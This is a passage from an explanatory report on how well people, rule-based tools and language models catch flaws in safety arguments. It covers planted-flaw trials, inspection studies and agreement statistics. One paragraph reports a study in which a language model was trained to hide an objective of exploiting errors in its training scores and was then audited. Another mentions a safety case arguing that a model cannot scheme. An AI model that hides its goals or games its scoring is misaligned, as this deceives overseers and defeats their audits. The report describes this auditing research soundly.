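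Graydon surveyed 20 papers that propose formalising safety arguments in some way and found no substantial evidence in any of them that it helps. Nobody knew how often human reviewers miss formal fallacies. He suggested having one group of volunteers review an argument for informal fallacies only, as if software had already checked the rest, while another group looked for both kinds. The difference in time would show how much work the software saves, and the number of formal fallacies the second group missed would show how many more the software catches. He also wanted to test how quickly and how well managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors read formal arguments, since many of them never studied symbolic logic. A notation that prevents a few formal fallacies could make a system less safe if it stops the people who maintain the system from understanding the argument.

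Researchers can count the fallacies reviewers miss only if they already know which ones an argument contains. Formal fallacies are the easiest to plant because their definitions are exact, so nobody can dispute whether one is present, but they may be the least useful to study. Graydon points out that none of the seven kinds of fallacy that reviewers had found in three real safety arguments was strictly formal.

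Holloway and Johnson (2014), in *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence*, proposed testing how well regulators judge safety arguments. Critics of safety cases say that judging one takes more competence than checking compliance with a detailed standard, because a safety case may use any method and any form of argument. Holloway and Johnson would first survey what aviation regulators in the United States and Europe know and do. They would then run small experiments to test whether regulators can rank arguments for the same conclusion by strength, and can judge whether an argument is adequate when it does not rely on compliance with existing standards.

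They thought the chance of recruiting enough regulators for a statistically significant result was minuscule, and they listed "fantasy" among the paper's keywords. They would also have to invent a system realistic enough to be worth judging but simple enough to have a right answer. They thought only their hypothesis about ranking arguments could be tested on people who are not regulators.

A modest experiment may still be feasible. Researchers would need about 80 reviews of flawed arguments per method to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a method that finds 80% of planted flaws from one that finds 60%, at the usual 5% significance level. They would need a similar number of reviews of clean arguments to measure false alarms. If each assessor read four short arguments of each kind, 20 assessors per method would be roughly enough, though a few more would be better because one person's verdicts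 tend to be similar.

### Requirements and code with known defects

Software engineers have run many such experiments on documents other than safety arguments. *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, by Basili, Green and colleagues, reports one in which professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center looked for defects that the researchers had planted in requirements documents, which describe what a program must do. One of these documents, a 17-page specification for a cash machine, contained 29 defects.

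The developers first used their usual method, which relied on a list of common concerns. Two days later they learned perspective-based reading, in which each reader takes the role of someone who will use the document and produces something from it. A reader acting as a tester devises a test for each requirement, one acting as a designer sketches a design, and one acting as a user drafts a manual. Basili and colleagues then worked out what teams of three would have found by combining the results of people who had worked alone. The table shows the average share of planted defects found.

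| Run and documents | One reader, usual method | One reader, perspective | Three readers, usual method | Three readers, perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, cash machine and car park | 21% | 25% | 44% | 53% |
| 1994, NASA flight software | 14% | 13% | 30% | 31% |
| 1995, cash machine and car park | 25% | 32% | 48% | 62% |
| 1995, NASA flight software | 47% | 51% | 79% | 85% |

The 1995 differences between teams were statistically significant, as was the difference between single readers on the cash machine and car park documents. But everyone used the new method second, and no group used the old one twice, so part of the gain may have come from practice. In most conditions a single professional missed more than two-thirds of the defects. Years of experience in the role made no clear difference.

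The team results also show that readers overlook many of the same defects. In 1995, single readers using the usual method found 24.6% of the defects in the cash machine and car park documents. If their misses had been independent, teams of three would have found 1 − (1 − 0.246)³, or about 57%, but the simulated teams found 48%. Teams of readers with different perspectives came slightly closer to independence, finding 62% against an expected 69%. A second or third assessor who reads a safety case in the same way as the first will therefore add less than if their misses were independent.

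Porter and Votta's *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* compared three ways of reading specifications. Teams of three used their own judgement, a checklist, or scenarios. Each scenario was a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault, and each team member used a different one. The experiment was first run with 48 graduate students and later repeated with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. The faults were natural ones that the researchers had found in two specifications, 42 in one and 26 in the other. If the researchers overlooked any, the true detection rates were lower.

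Student teams found 51% of the known faults with scenarios and 35% with checklists or unaided judgement. Professional teams found 38% and 21%. Scenario teams did better although the scenarios covered only about half of the faults that the checklist covered. Checklists were no better than unaided judgement for either group, and they were worse for the professionals, though only four professional inspections used them. Meetings to pool the results did not help either. Professional teams discovered 5.0% of the faults for the first time at the meeting, but failed to record another 6.7% that a member had already found.

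Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger experiment with code, reported in *Less is More*. They planted two security weaknesses in 160 lines of a program for registering users on a website. The program wrote users' private details to a log file when an error occurred, and it protected passwords with an outdated algorithm. The 150 participants, most of them professional software engineers, reviewed the code online after each receiving one of four sets of instructions.

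| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the leak to the log file | Found the outdated algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist fitted to this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The paper prints the last figure as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%. Braz and colleagues report that reviewers who were asked to look for security problems were eight times more likely to find one, but that figure is a ratio of odds. These reviewers found about 54% of the weaknesses and the uninstructed reviewers found 12%, a four-and-a-half-fold difference. Checklists made no significant difference, even the one fitted to the code. Every participant saw the same flawed program, so the experiment cannot show whether the instruction also made people report more problems that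 did not exist.

Some of the uninstructed reviewers said that security was not their responsibility, and one assumed that somebody would assess it separately. People made the same kind of assumption about the Nimrod safety case. Anyone who tests reviewers of safety arguments should therefore word the instructions carefully, because reviewers who are told to find the flaw will do better than assessors deciding whether the system may enter service.

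These results suggest that checklists help reviewers little, and that procedures requiring them to produce something help more. For a safety argument, that could mean asking one assessor to write down how a tired nurse might misuse the pump and another to plan its maintenance for ten years. Whether this would help needs its own test, because reviewing a safety argument is a different task. A reader of requirements mostly checks whether statements are clear, complete and consistent, and a reviewer of code can compare it with published catalogues of known weaknesses. A reader of a safety argument must also decide, without a catalogue to settle the question, whether the evidence is good enough for the claim.

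### Reactor steel and a hidden objective

The nuclear industry has tested its inspectors in a similar way. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, the European Commission's research centre and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency organised the Programme for the Inspection of Steel Components (PISC). Teams from many countries used ultrasound to search thick blocks of steel, like the walls of a reactor vessel, for flaws that the organisers had planted. The organisers then cut up the blocks to check what flaws they contained.

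In the early trials, teams that followed the standard American procedure missed many of the flaws. Later trials showed that other procedures could do much better, and that a flaw's type could affect detection more than its size. Regulators had previously trusted the standard procedure based on engineering judgement, much as they now trust methods of reviewing safety cases. The industry has since moved towards requiring inspectors to prove their skill on test blocks with known flaws.

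Trial organisers can check an ultrasound team's report of a crack by cutting open the steel, but the only check on an assessor's objection that a safety argument has too little evidence is another person's opinion. Organisers can also measure cracks and work out how large one must be before inspectors find it reliably, whereas nobody has a comparable scale for flaws in reasoning.

Researchers have also used a planted flaw to test people who examine AI systems. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the automated scoring used in its training, an objective it would not readily reveal. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three teams, which could examine the model's internal workings and training data as well as exchange messages with it, found the objective. The fourth team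 could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

This experiment tested how well people investigate a system, whereas an assessor of a safety case usually judges a system through documents that its developer has chosen. The difference between the teams suggests what an assessor might lose by relying on those documents, but the restricted group had only one team, so skill or luck could also explain the difference. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%. All the teams examined the same altered model, so the experiment could not show how often such teams would report a hidden objective in a model that had none.

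### Limits of planted flaws

Researchers can plant only the flaws they can think of. An assessor who finds a wrong detector model or a missing test report has shown some skill, but the flaws that matter most in a new kind of system may be ones nobody in the field would think to plant. Researchers can partly address this by borrowing flaws from real cases. For example, they could adapt the warning system at Guam, which managers had mostly switched off, into an alarm that a hospital has silenced on most of its pumps. Such flaws have at least deceived competent people before, though they will still resemble past accidents more than future ones.

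Omissions are harder to plant than errors. To seed the flat battery as a missing hazard, a researcher must remove every mention of the battery without leaving an odd gap, such as a numbered list of hazards that skips from 6 to 8. Omissions also test a different skill, because reviewers must think of the missing hazard unprompted instead of questioning a statement on the page. An experiment could easily include many errors and few omissions, and its results would then favour methods that check what is written over methods that make assessors think of what is missing. Researchers should at least report results for the two kinds of flaw separately.

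Researchers also cannot be sure that the arguments without seeded flaws are sound, so an objection they count as a false alarm may be a real flaw they overlooked. Basili and colleagues had to revise their lists of defects after the 1995 run and mark the earlier reviews again, even though their documents were under 30 pages long. An experiment on safety arguments would need a panel to rule on unexpected objections without knowing which judging method had produced each one.

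Students are the easiest people to recruit, but they may differ from assessors. Porter and Votta concluded that students can be an adequate model for professionals, because almost all the statistical comparisons gave the same result in both groups. The students found more faults, however, possibly because they were taking a course in formal methods and much of each specification was in a formal notation. Student experiments may therefore show which of two methods is better even if they give the wrong detection rates. That is less certain for safety arguments, where assessors may catch a flaw only because they have seen a similar system fail.

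Flaws may also be much more common in experiments than in practice, and people miss a larger share of things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for a tool in pictures crowded with other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Later work by Wolfe and colleagues attributed most of this increase to people becoming less willing to report a tool, which also reduced false alarms.

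If assessors behave like people searching for a tool, a reviewer who finds 80% of flaws in an experiment could apply a stricter threshold for reporting them in practice and find 53%, with no loss of ability. The effect may be smaller or larger for assessors, because spotting a tool takes a second or two and reading a safety case can take weeks. It also depends on what counts as a flaw, since only flaws that should stop a system from entering service are likely to be rare.

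If only 5% of the arguments in an experiment were flawed, it would take 1,600 reviews to collect 80 of flawed ones. Yu and colleagues note that manual review is already slow, which is one reason for interest in language models as reviewers. Airport security tests screeners on rare targets with software that inserts images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. A regulator could similarly put a flawed argument into its assessors' ordinary work, but writing a false safety case good enough to pass as real could take months, and assessors would probably recognise it if they saw it again.

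## Tests of automated reviewers against known flaws

A seeded-flaw experiment needs people to write flawed arguments and more people to review them, but software can do the reviewing. Yu and colleagues had four language models produce 960 reviews of assurance cases. Human reviewers are much slower. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people spent about four person-months on a single document, Google DeepMind's argument that its AI model could not scheme, meaning work covertly against its developers.

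The comparison favours the software, because each of the 960 reviews covered only one stage of a fairly short argument. A member of Yu's team also had to grade each review by hand on three scales, because nobody had a list of the flaws that the models should have found. When software can judge thousands of arguments, the time-consuming work shifts to checking which of its judgements are right.

### Rules with exact answers

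When software applies fixed rules, people rarely need to grade its output. Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2016 that such software could detect some fallacies in safety arguments. One simple rule would be that no claim may appear among its own premises. If the argument is stored as a diagram, a program can follow the arrows down from each claim and report any path that leads back to it, which breaks the rule by definition.

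The exact definition also limits what the program can find. The hospital pump's argument would pass, because leaving out the flat battery breaks no rule about how claims connect. Yu and colleagues mention a more ambitious tool from 2023, which matches patterns in the text of an assurance case, but they think its restrictive model of what a case can contain limits it.

### Language models and their answer keys

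A language model can read an argument written in ordinary prose and raise doubts that no rule defines. *CoDefeater* (2024) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could find defeaters, or reasons for doubt, in two arguments. The first, about the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, from damage by its own beam, had about 60 claims and 103 known defeaters. The second, about a small drone's battery, had six claims and 20 known defeaters.

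The answer key was a set of defeaters that people had already written, plus a list from one of the paper's authors. Two authors marked whether the model's output matched each entry completely, partly or not at all. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The model completely matched more than half of the defeaters.

*CoDefeater* reports a hit rate but no false-alarm rate. If a model matched 12 of the drone's 20 defeaters, it would score 60% whether it had made 12 suggestions or 200, though an engineer would have to read all 200. The paper also reports that the model found feasible defeaters that were not on the list. This is encouraging, but it means the list was incomplete, so the score measures how closely the model's suggestions matched those of the people who wrote the list.

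Viger and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 172 defeaters for the safety arguments of the collider and a car's adaptive cruise control. Two reviewers graded them without a list of known flaws, giving 0, 1 or 2 points each for stating what was wrong, where in the argument, and why it mattered. One defeater was that the collider relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous beam losses. It got full marks for what and where, but only 1 for why, because it merely assumed that the monitors might fail. The reviewers often disagreed. They gave the same grade to 42 of the 75 explanations of why the cruise-control defeaters mattered, about as many as expected by chance.

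Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, tried to replace the two reviewers with a program. They trained it mostly on defeaters that the reviewers had graded alike, then tested it on 92 others, most of which the reviewers had graded differently. Measured against the two reviewers together, the program's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.84. Against either reviewer alone, its scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.69.

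The higher figure is misleading because the program gave the top grade to 169 of the 184 parts it graded (a "what" and a "why" for each of the 92 defeaters). Always giving the top grade would have matched the first reviewer 55% of the time and the second 68%. The program matched them about 55% and 56% of the time, so it did no better. Rohlinger and colleagues also report that it agreed with each reviewer better than the reviewers agreed with each other, but that was easy to achieve on items chosen largely because the reviewers disagreed.

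### Four models review four assurance cases

Yu and colleagues tested four language models as reviewers: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model reviewed four cases, which covered a car's lane-management system, part of Baidu's self-driving software, a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief, and the security of an instant-messaging server. It worked through the four stages of Kelly's review, five times each, under three kinds of instruction. The simplest gave only the notation, the case and a description of the stage. The second added a step-by-step procedure, and the third also included a worked example of a review.

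Companies keep real reviews confidential, so there were no reference reviews to compare against. Two co-authors graded a sample and agreed on guidelines, and one of them then rated every review for informativeness, coherence (how free it was of invented content) and usefulness. The table gives the average ratings for the fourth stage, in which the reviewer looks for defeaters, when it had the fullest instructions. Ratings run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

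| Model | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.30 | 2.70 | 3.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 3.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.20 | 2.35 | 3.55 |

The models explained their objections in detail, but the objections were only moderately useful at the stage that depends most on judgement. A busy assessor could easily mistake the detail for insight. The ratings are the opinion of one person, who did not compare the reviews with a list of real flaws.

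The models also scored the cases on the same scale, from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Each model's average score across the four cases fell between 2.5 and 3.75 under all the instructions and at every stage. Agreement among the four models was close to chance, with kappas between −0.16 and 0.15. Such scores would not help a regulator tell a strong case from a weak one.

Yu and colleagues had some known flaws to work with, because the pump's case uses the same labels for different claims and leaves some claims without support. DeepSeek-R1 correctly objected that nothing supported the claim that the designers had dealt with overdoses. Gemini 2.0 Flash made the same objection but extended it to the claim about underdoses, which does have support, apparently because both claims are labeled G3. The models usually found at least half of the five duplicated labels, and GPT-4.1 found all five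 in one review.

These are a hit, a false alarm and several misses, but they appear only as illustrations. Counting them over all the reviews of the pump would have given real rates for structural flaws. A short rule-based program would have found every duplicated label, so language models are a poor choice for that part of a review. The test was also unfair to the language models because they often objected to cited documents that they had not been given, which an assessor with the full file would not have done.

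### Graydon and Lehman's review

Graydon and Lehman (2025), of NASA's Langley Research Center, reviewed 14 such proposals in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, more than half of them workshop papers or preprints. Seven proposed that language models write arguments or parts of them, six that they suggest defeaters, and four that they translate arguments into a formal language, with some proposing more than one use. Twelve of the 14 gave better results as a reason for using the models, but only eight described any study of whether the models worked. Graydon and Lehman sorted these studies into three kinds.

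Four works tested a model's knowledge of notation. One set of questions asked how many kinds of element a goal structure has and whether a parent element can have several children. A model may have learned the answers from manuals that are freely available online. Even a model that understands the notation may know nothing about pumps or aircraft. Graydon and Lehman compare mistaking knowledge of the notation for knowledge of the system to confusing a picture of an aeroplane with an aeroplane.

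Six works, including *CoDefeater*, checked whether a model could reproduce something that people had written, such as an argument or a list of defeaters. Graydon and Lehman's main objection is that the answers may have been in the models' training data, since the examples came from papers published before the training cutoff. A model trained on a paper that prints an argument with its defeaters can score well by repeating them, but its score will fall on unpublished arguments, which are the kind regulators receive.

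Graydon and Lehman also doubt that the examples were worth reproducing, because the examples were small cases from academic papers. Certifying an aircraft involves far more, including several long standards on safety assessment, software and electronic hardware, which such examples hardly mention. A human list also doesn't show how many defeaters there should be. One group reported that a model had not produced the "right number", and Graydon and Lehman ask what the right number is.

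Comparison with human lists is also difficult because engineers don't agree on what belongs in them. Some published defeaters are ordinary failures, such as a loss of power, that a hazard analysis should already have found. If a model lists a flat pump battery as a defeater, it may only be repeating earlier work, or it may have found something the analysts missed. Graydon and Lehman ask whether searching for defeaters adds to safety analysis or replaces it, and whether it is worth the cost.

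Other studies compared models or ways of instructing them, usually by how well each matched a human original. Such comparisons can help improve a technique, but the best performer may still not be good enough to use. In Yu's later experiment, DeepSeek-R1 performed best but was only moderately useful at finding defeaters. Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had shown these tools to be effective, or shown that any ability they have extends to full safety arguments in any field.

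### Studies since the review

Later work answers these objections only in part. Yu and colleagues chose the Baidu case because it was recent, but they acknowledge that the models may have seen some of the cases in training. Papers from 2017 and 2019 had described the other three cases, and all four models had training cutoffs of October 2023 or later. DeepSeek-R1, which had the latest cutoff, did best. GPT-4o, which had the earliest, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worst, with almost the same average. Yu and colleagues suggest that the earlier cutoff might explain GPT-4o's weakness, and contamination could have the same effect. But Gemini had the same cutoff month as GPT-4.1, which came second, so cutoffs explain at most part of the difference.

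The objection about small examples applies less to the study of GPT-4's defeaters. The collider is a real machine, and its full argument has 506 elements, compared with 76 in the largest case Yu and colleagues used. But the researchers used only fragments of the argument, and two reviewers who often disagreed decided what counted as a good defeater. *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters* (Khakzad Shahandashti, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo for the same task.

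Comparison with human work is still common. Seldon (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, compares the hazard analyses and safety requirements that models produce with those of experienced engineers. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) trains models to distinguish human-written assurance cases from those written by language models, and labels the human ones as ground truth. That label is accurate for authorship but is not a mark of quality, since people also wrote the flawed Nimrod safety case. The same paper has models infer missing links in an argument. This task has an exact answer, but the answer is only the link that the original author drew.

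*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, covering who raised it, how they found it, which part of the system it affects, and how the developers resolved it. These records may help with the answer keys, because researchers could use them to separate defeaters that led to a design change from those that someone added to lengthen a list. The paper tries the cards on two systems and leaves user studies to later work.

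All the language models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released much more capable ones, so the published scores probably understate what current models can do. No published study appears to have given newer models safety arguments with planted flaws and counted both the flaws they found and their false alarms. Repeating the old tests on newer models would prove little, because the arguments and some of the defeater lists have been public for longer, and these models are more likely to have trained on them.

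### A sounder test

A better test would begin with arguments that no model has seen. A regulator could supply confidential ones with the owners' consent, or engineers could write new ones about invented systems. Invented arguments are easier to share, but they risk being as small and tidy as the academic examples. Researchers could check whether a confidential argument has leaked by giving a model the first half and asking it to continue. If the model reproduces later passages word for word, it has seen the argument before. If it doesn't, it may still have seen the argument, so the document's origin matters more than this check.

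The researchers would then make several versions of each argument, one clean and the others each with a single flaw, such as the wrong air detector in the pump's bench test. People should write the flaws, or at least rewrite them. If a language model inserts them, a reviewing model might notice a change of style and flag the right passage for the wrong reason. The clean versions also need harmless edits of similar length, so that an edit alone doesn't reveal a flaw.

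Running a model many times on the same argument shows how consistent it is, but adds little evidence about how it would do on other arguments. The 960 reviews by Yu and colleagues covered only four arguments. To estimate how often a tool finds planted flaws, researchers need dozens of arguments about different systems, with different kinds of flaws. They don't need to make flaws rare, as they would when testing human reviewers, because a model that starts each review afresh cannot learn from earlier reviews that most arguments are sound.

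The most important addition would be to measure how people perform with the tool. Graydon and Lehman point out that a person will still have to supervise the software's output, which is a different task from reviewing, and that nobody knows how well people supervise in this setting. Yu and colleagues also warn that reviewers may rely on the software too much.

Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 60% of flaws, the tool finds 70%, and their misses are independent. A reviewer who reads as carefully as before and accepts every correct alarm will find 1 − 0.4 × 0.3, or 88%. If the reviewer relaxes when the tool is silent and finds only a fifth of the flaws the tool misses, the total falls to 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20, or 76%. If the tool also raises so many false alarms that the reviewer dismisses a third of the correct alarms, the total falls to about 53%, less than the reviewer finds alone.

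The test should therefore compare assessors who work alone with assessors who use the tool, and report separately on the flaws that the tool misses. If the assisted group finds fewer of those flaws than the unassisted group, the tool is making its users less careful. A third group should get a cheaper aid. Graydon and Lehman suggest that if models only absorb common patterns of defeaters, engineers could give people a checklist of those patterns instead. But checklists did little to help reviewers of code and requirements, so a procedure that requires each assessor to produce something would be a more demanding comparison for the tool.

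The researchers would also have to keep the arguments secret, since any published set could become training data. Sending the arguments to a model on its developer's servers could also leak them, unless the developer agrees not to store them. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the answer key, so an independent panel that can see the arguments would have to check it for them. If the arguments stay secret, the researchers could test the next model on them too.

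## Agreement between assessors as a stand-in for accuracy

Most of the tests described so far need a known right answer from a source such as an accident, a planted flaw or a list of known defeaters. A regulator can measure agreement without one, by giving the same safety case to two assessors who do not confer and comparing their verdicts. If the verdicts differ, one assessor is wrong, but both may still be wrong if they accept the case.

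### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

The simplest measure is the percentage of arguments on which two assessors give the same verdict. It flatters assessors who accept nearly everything, because they would agree most of the time even if they read nothing. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, allows for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreements, and pₑ is the share expected by chance if each assessor kept the same acceptance rate but gave verdicts at random. Suppose two assessors judge the same 100 safety arguments.

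| | Second assessor accepts | Second assessor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor accepts | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First assessor rejects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two assessors agree on 80 of the 100 arguments, so pₒ is 0.80. Each accepts 80%, so by chance both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes pₑ 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. This low figure reflects the fact that the second assessor accepts half of the arguments that the first rejects, which would matter to a regulator.

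Kappa also depends on the mix of arguments. If the assessors each rejected half of the arguments and still agreed on 80%, chance would account for only 50% agreement and kappa would be 0.60. Kappa can therefore differ between two studies with different mixes even if their assessors are equally careful.

For grades on a numerical scale, researchers use the intraclass correlation. It is the share of the variance in the grades (their average squared distance from the mean) that comes from differences between the arguments:

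ICC = V(arguments) / (V(arguments) + V(assessors) + V(remainder))

V(assessors) is the variance due to some assessors being more lenient than others, and V(remainder) covers everything else, including carelessness and disagreements about particular arguments. If the variance between arguments is 4, V(assessors) is 1 and V(remainder) is 3, the intraclass correlation is 4/8, or 0.5. Some versions leave out V(assessors), which gives 4/7, or 0.57. Leaving it out is reasonable if only the ranking of the arguments matters, but a regulator with a pass mark should include it, because a harsh assessor will fail arguments that a lenient one would pass.

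The arguments that reach a regulator are more alike than a typical set of classroom examples, because developers have usually repaired the obvious gaps. If V(arguments) fell from 4 to 1 and nothing else changed, the intraclass correlation would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, even though the assessors were just as careful.

Assessors can also seem to agree because they use the same words to mean different things. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, a review of the evidence on expert judgements of safety risk, point out that people interpret phrases such as "medium likelihood" very differently. Two assessors might both rate the risk of a flat battery "low" when one means 1 in 100 a year and the other 1 in 10,000. Ratings like these would produce a high kappa despite a hundredfold difference in the risks the assessors had in mind.

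### The reliability ceiling

Disagreement limits how accurate a judging method can be. Write the grade that an assessor gives an argument as X = T + E, where T is the average grade that all assessors using the method would give it, and E is this assessor's departure from the average. If E is unrelated to T, the method's reliability is the share of the variance that comes from T:

reliability = V(T) / V(X)

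Let Y be any criterion, such as the system's later accident record. If E is also unrelated to Y, the grade can be related to Y only through T, so

correlation(X, Y) = correlation(T, Y) × √reliability

If the criterion's reliability is set to 1 in Spearman's formula, the correlation between the grade and the criterion cannot exceed the square root of the grade's reliability, because no correlation can exceed 1. A reliability of 0.5 therefore caps validity at √0.5, or about 0.71.

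Averaging several assessors' grades raises the limit that reliability places on accuracy. If one assessor's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k assessors' grades is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

| Reliability of one assessor | Highest possible validity, one assessor | Highest possible validity, average of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

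The ceiling applies to the average assessor, and an individual can sometimes exceed it. An assessor who knows that the pump's air detector has failed in another product will grade differently from colleagues for a good reason. That difference counts as error in the reliability figure, even though it is related to the outcome.

Because of the ceiling, low agreement can rule out a method. A regulator who finds that a staged review has a reliability of 0.25 knows, without any accident data, that one assessor's grade cannot be a good guide to safety. But the formula sets no lower limit on validity. Assessors who graded safety cases by counting pages would agree perfectly, though their grades might have nothing to do with safety. Graydon and Holloway give the simplest example, a method that always reports medium confidence and is therefore perfectly repeatable. Kappa and the intraclass correlation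 would reveal the problem with that method, since they are undefined when every verdict is the same, but they would show perfect agreement for page counting.

### Two reviewers and three safety cases

The most detailed published comparison of two people reading the same safety arguments is a by-product of Greenwell and colleagues' study of which fallacies occur in real safety arguments. Two of the researchers independently read three safety cases, highlighted any reasoning that seemed faulty and noted why. They then combined their lists and decided together which comments identified real fallacies.

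Two of the cases came from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. One supported a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft so that more could fly in the same airspace, and the reviewers read its nine pages of diagrams. The other was a preliminary argument for managing the member states' airspace as a whole, and the reviewers read two pages of its diagrams. The third case was an argument, in 22 pages of bulleted text, that a clay formation in Switzerland could safely hold radioactive waste for at least ten million years.

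| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Distinct fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Radioactive waste | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The reviewers later decided that one of the three passages reviewer A had marked in the waste case was sound, which left two fallacies there. Across the three cases, only eight of the 45 fallacies were found by both reviewers. Kappa can't be calculated from these figures because nobody counted the inferences that neither reviewer marked.

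The low overlap has several causes. In the separation case, 15 of the 29 fallacies were repeats of a single inference, which offered evidence irrelevant to the claim. Reviewer B marked every instance, but reviewer A stopped after the first few. All four of the shared fallacies were instances of this inference. If the repeats count as one flaw, reviewer A found 12 flaws and reviewer B found four, with only one in common. Both objected to ambiguous language twice in this case, but in different places. Greenwell and colleagues suggest that reviewer A may have found more kinds of fallacy because that reviewer had more experience with logic.

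The reviewers agreed more about the whole-airspace case. Both objected that its two arguments ignored interactions between regions, such as one controller handing an aircraft over to another. They also agreed that the waste case was the most convincing of the three. Assessors may therefore agree about which argument is strongest while disagreeing about what is wrong with each. However, two people choosing at random from three cases would pick the same one a third of the time, so the reviewers' agreement on the waste case could be chance.

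Most of the disagreement seems to have come from flaws that only one reviewer had noticed, since the two accepted nearly all of each other's findings once they compared lists. Either reviewer alone would have missed many flaws, which is a reason to use more than one assessor. The study examined the form of the arguments and not the safety of the systems, so it does not show how many of the missed flaws mattered to safety.

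### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Two overlapping lists can also provide an estimate of how many flaws both reviewers missed. Biologists use the method to count fish in a pond. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch carries marks, the first catch probably contained about a fifth of the fish in the pond. Software engineers have borrowed this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects an inspection has missed. With n₁ flaws on one list, n₂ on the other and m on both,

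estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

For the separation case this gives 15 × 18 / 4, or about 68 fallacies, so the reviewers would have missed more than half of them. But the formula assumes the reviewers worked independently and each was equally likely to find any of the flaws. Reviewer A saw the repeated inference and chose to stop marking it, which reduced the overlap and inflated the estimate. Counting the repeats as one flaw gives 12 × 4 / 1 = 48, but that figure depends on a single shared flaw and would have been 24 if the reviewers had shared two.

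For the whole-airspace case, the estimate is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20 fallacies, of which the reviewers had found 14. No comparable quirk in the marking distorts this estimate, but it rests on only four shared flaws, and the reviewers may have been looking for different things. Reviewer A marked four irrelevant arguments and two omissions that reviewer B did not, while reviewer B marked more of the ambiguous language. Such specialisation also reduces overlap and makes the estimate too high.

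An estimate that is too low would be worse for safety. Suppose two assessors learned the same checklist from the same teacher, and each finds the same ten flaws in the pump's argument. The formula gives 10 × 10 / 10 = 10, which suggests that there are no others. If the checklist does not mention batteries, the flat battery will be missing from both lists and from the estimate.

### Thirty-one students and a formula

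Agreement has also been used as evidence that a calculated confidence score is accurate. In *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*, Cyra and Górski (2011) tested their own technique's formulas with 31 final-year Master's students in information technology. After a two-hour lecture on safety arguments, each student received five short arguments and worked with one of three types of reasoning step: independent lines of evidence for the same claim, premises that each cover part of the claim, or premises that must all be true.

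The students rated how well the premises, if true, would support the conclusion. They then received ten sets of ratings for the premises of each argument and rated the conclusion for each set, 50 ratings in all. They repeated ten of these so that the experimenters could check the students' consistency. Each rating consisted of a decision on a four-step scale from "rejectable" to "acceptable" and the student's confidence in that decision on a six-step scale.

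Cyra and Górski used 24 of the 31 questionnaires. They excluded one student for cheating, others for incomplete answers, and some for answers that seemed unreasonable, partly because those answers differed greatly from the rest of the group's. The table gives the typical difference (the square root of the average squared difference), measured in steps on the scale.

| Type of reasoning step | Repeat answer, confidence | Repeat answer, decision | Formula, confidence | Formula, decision |
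|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent lines of evidence | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 0.80 |
| Each premise covers part of the claim | 0.94 | 0.62 | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| Every premise must be true | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

When students were asked the same question twice, their answers typically moved by 0.62 to 1.03 steps (the "repeat answer" columns). One step on the confidence scale can be the difference between "with high confidence" and "with low confidence". The experimenters supplied the ratings of the premises, so the students did not have to read any evidence. Assessors of a real safety case would also have to rate the evidence, and would probably be less consistent.

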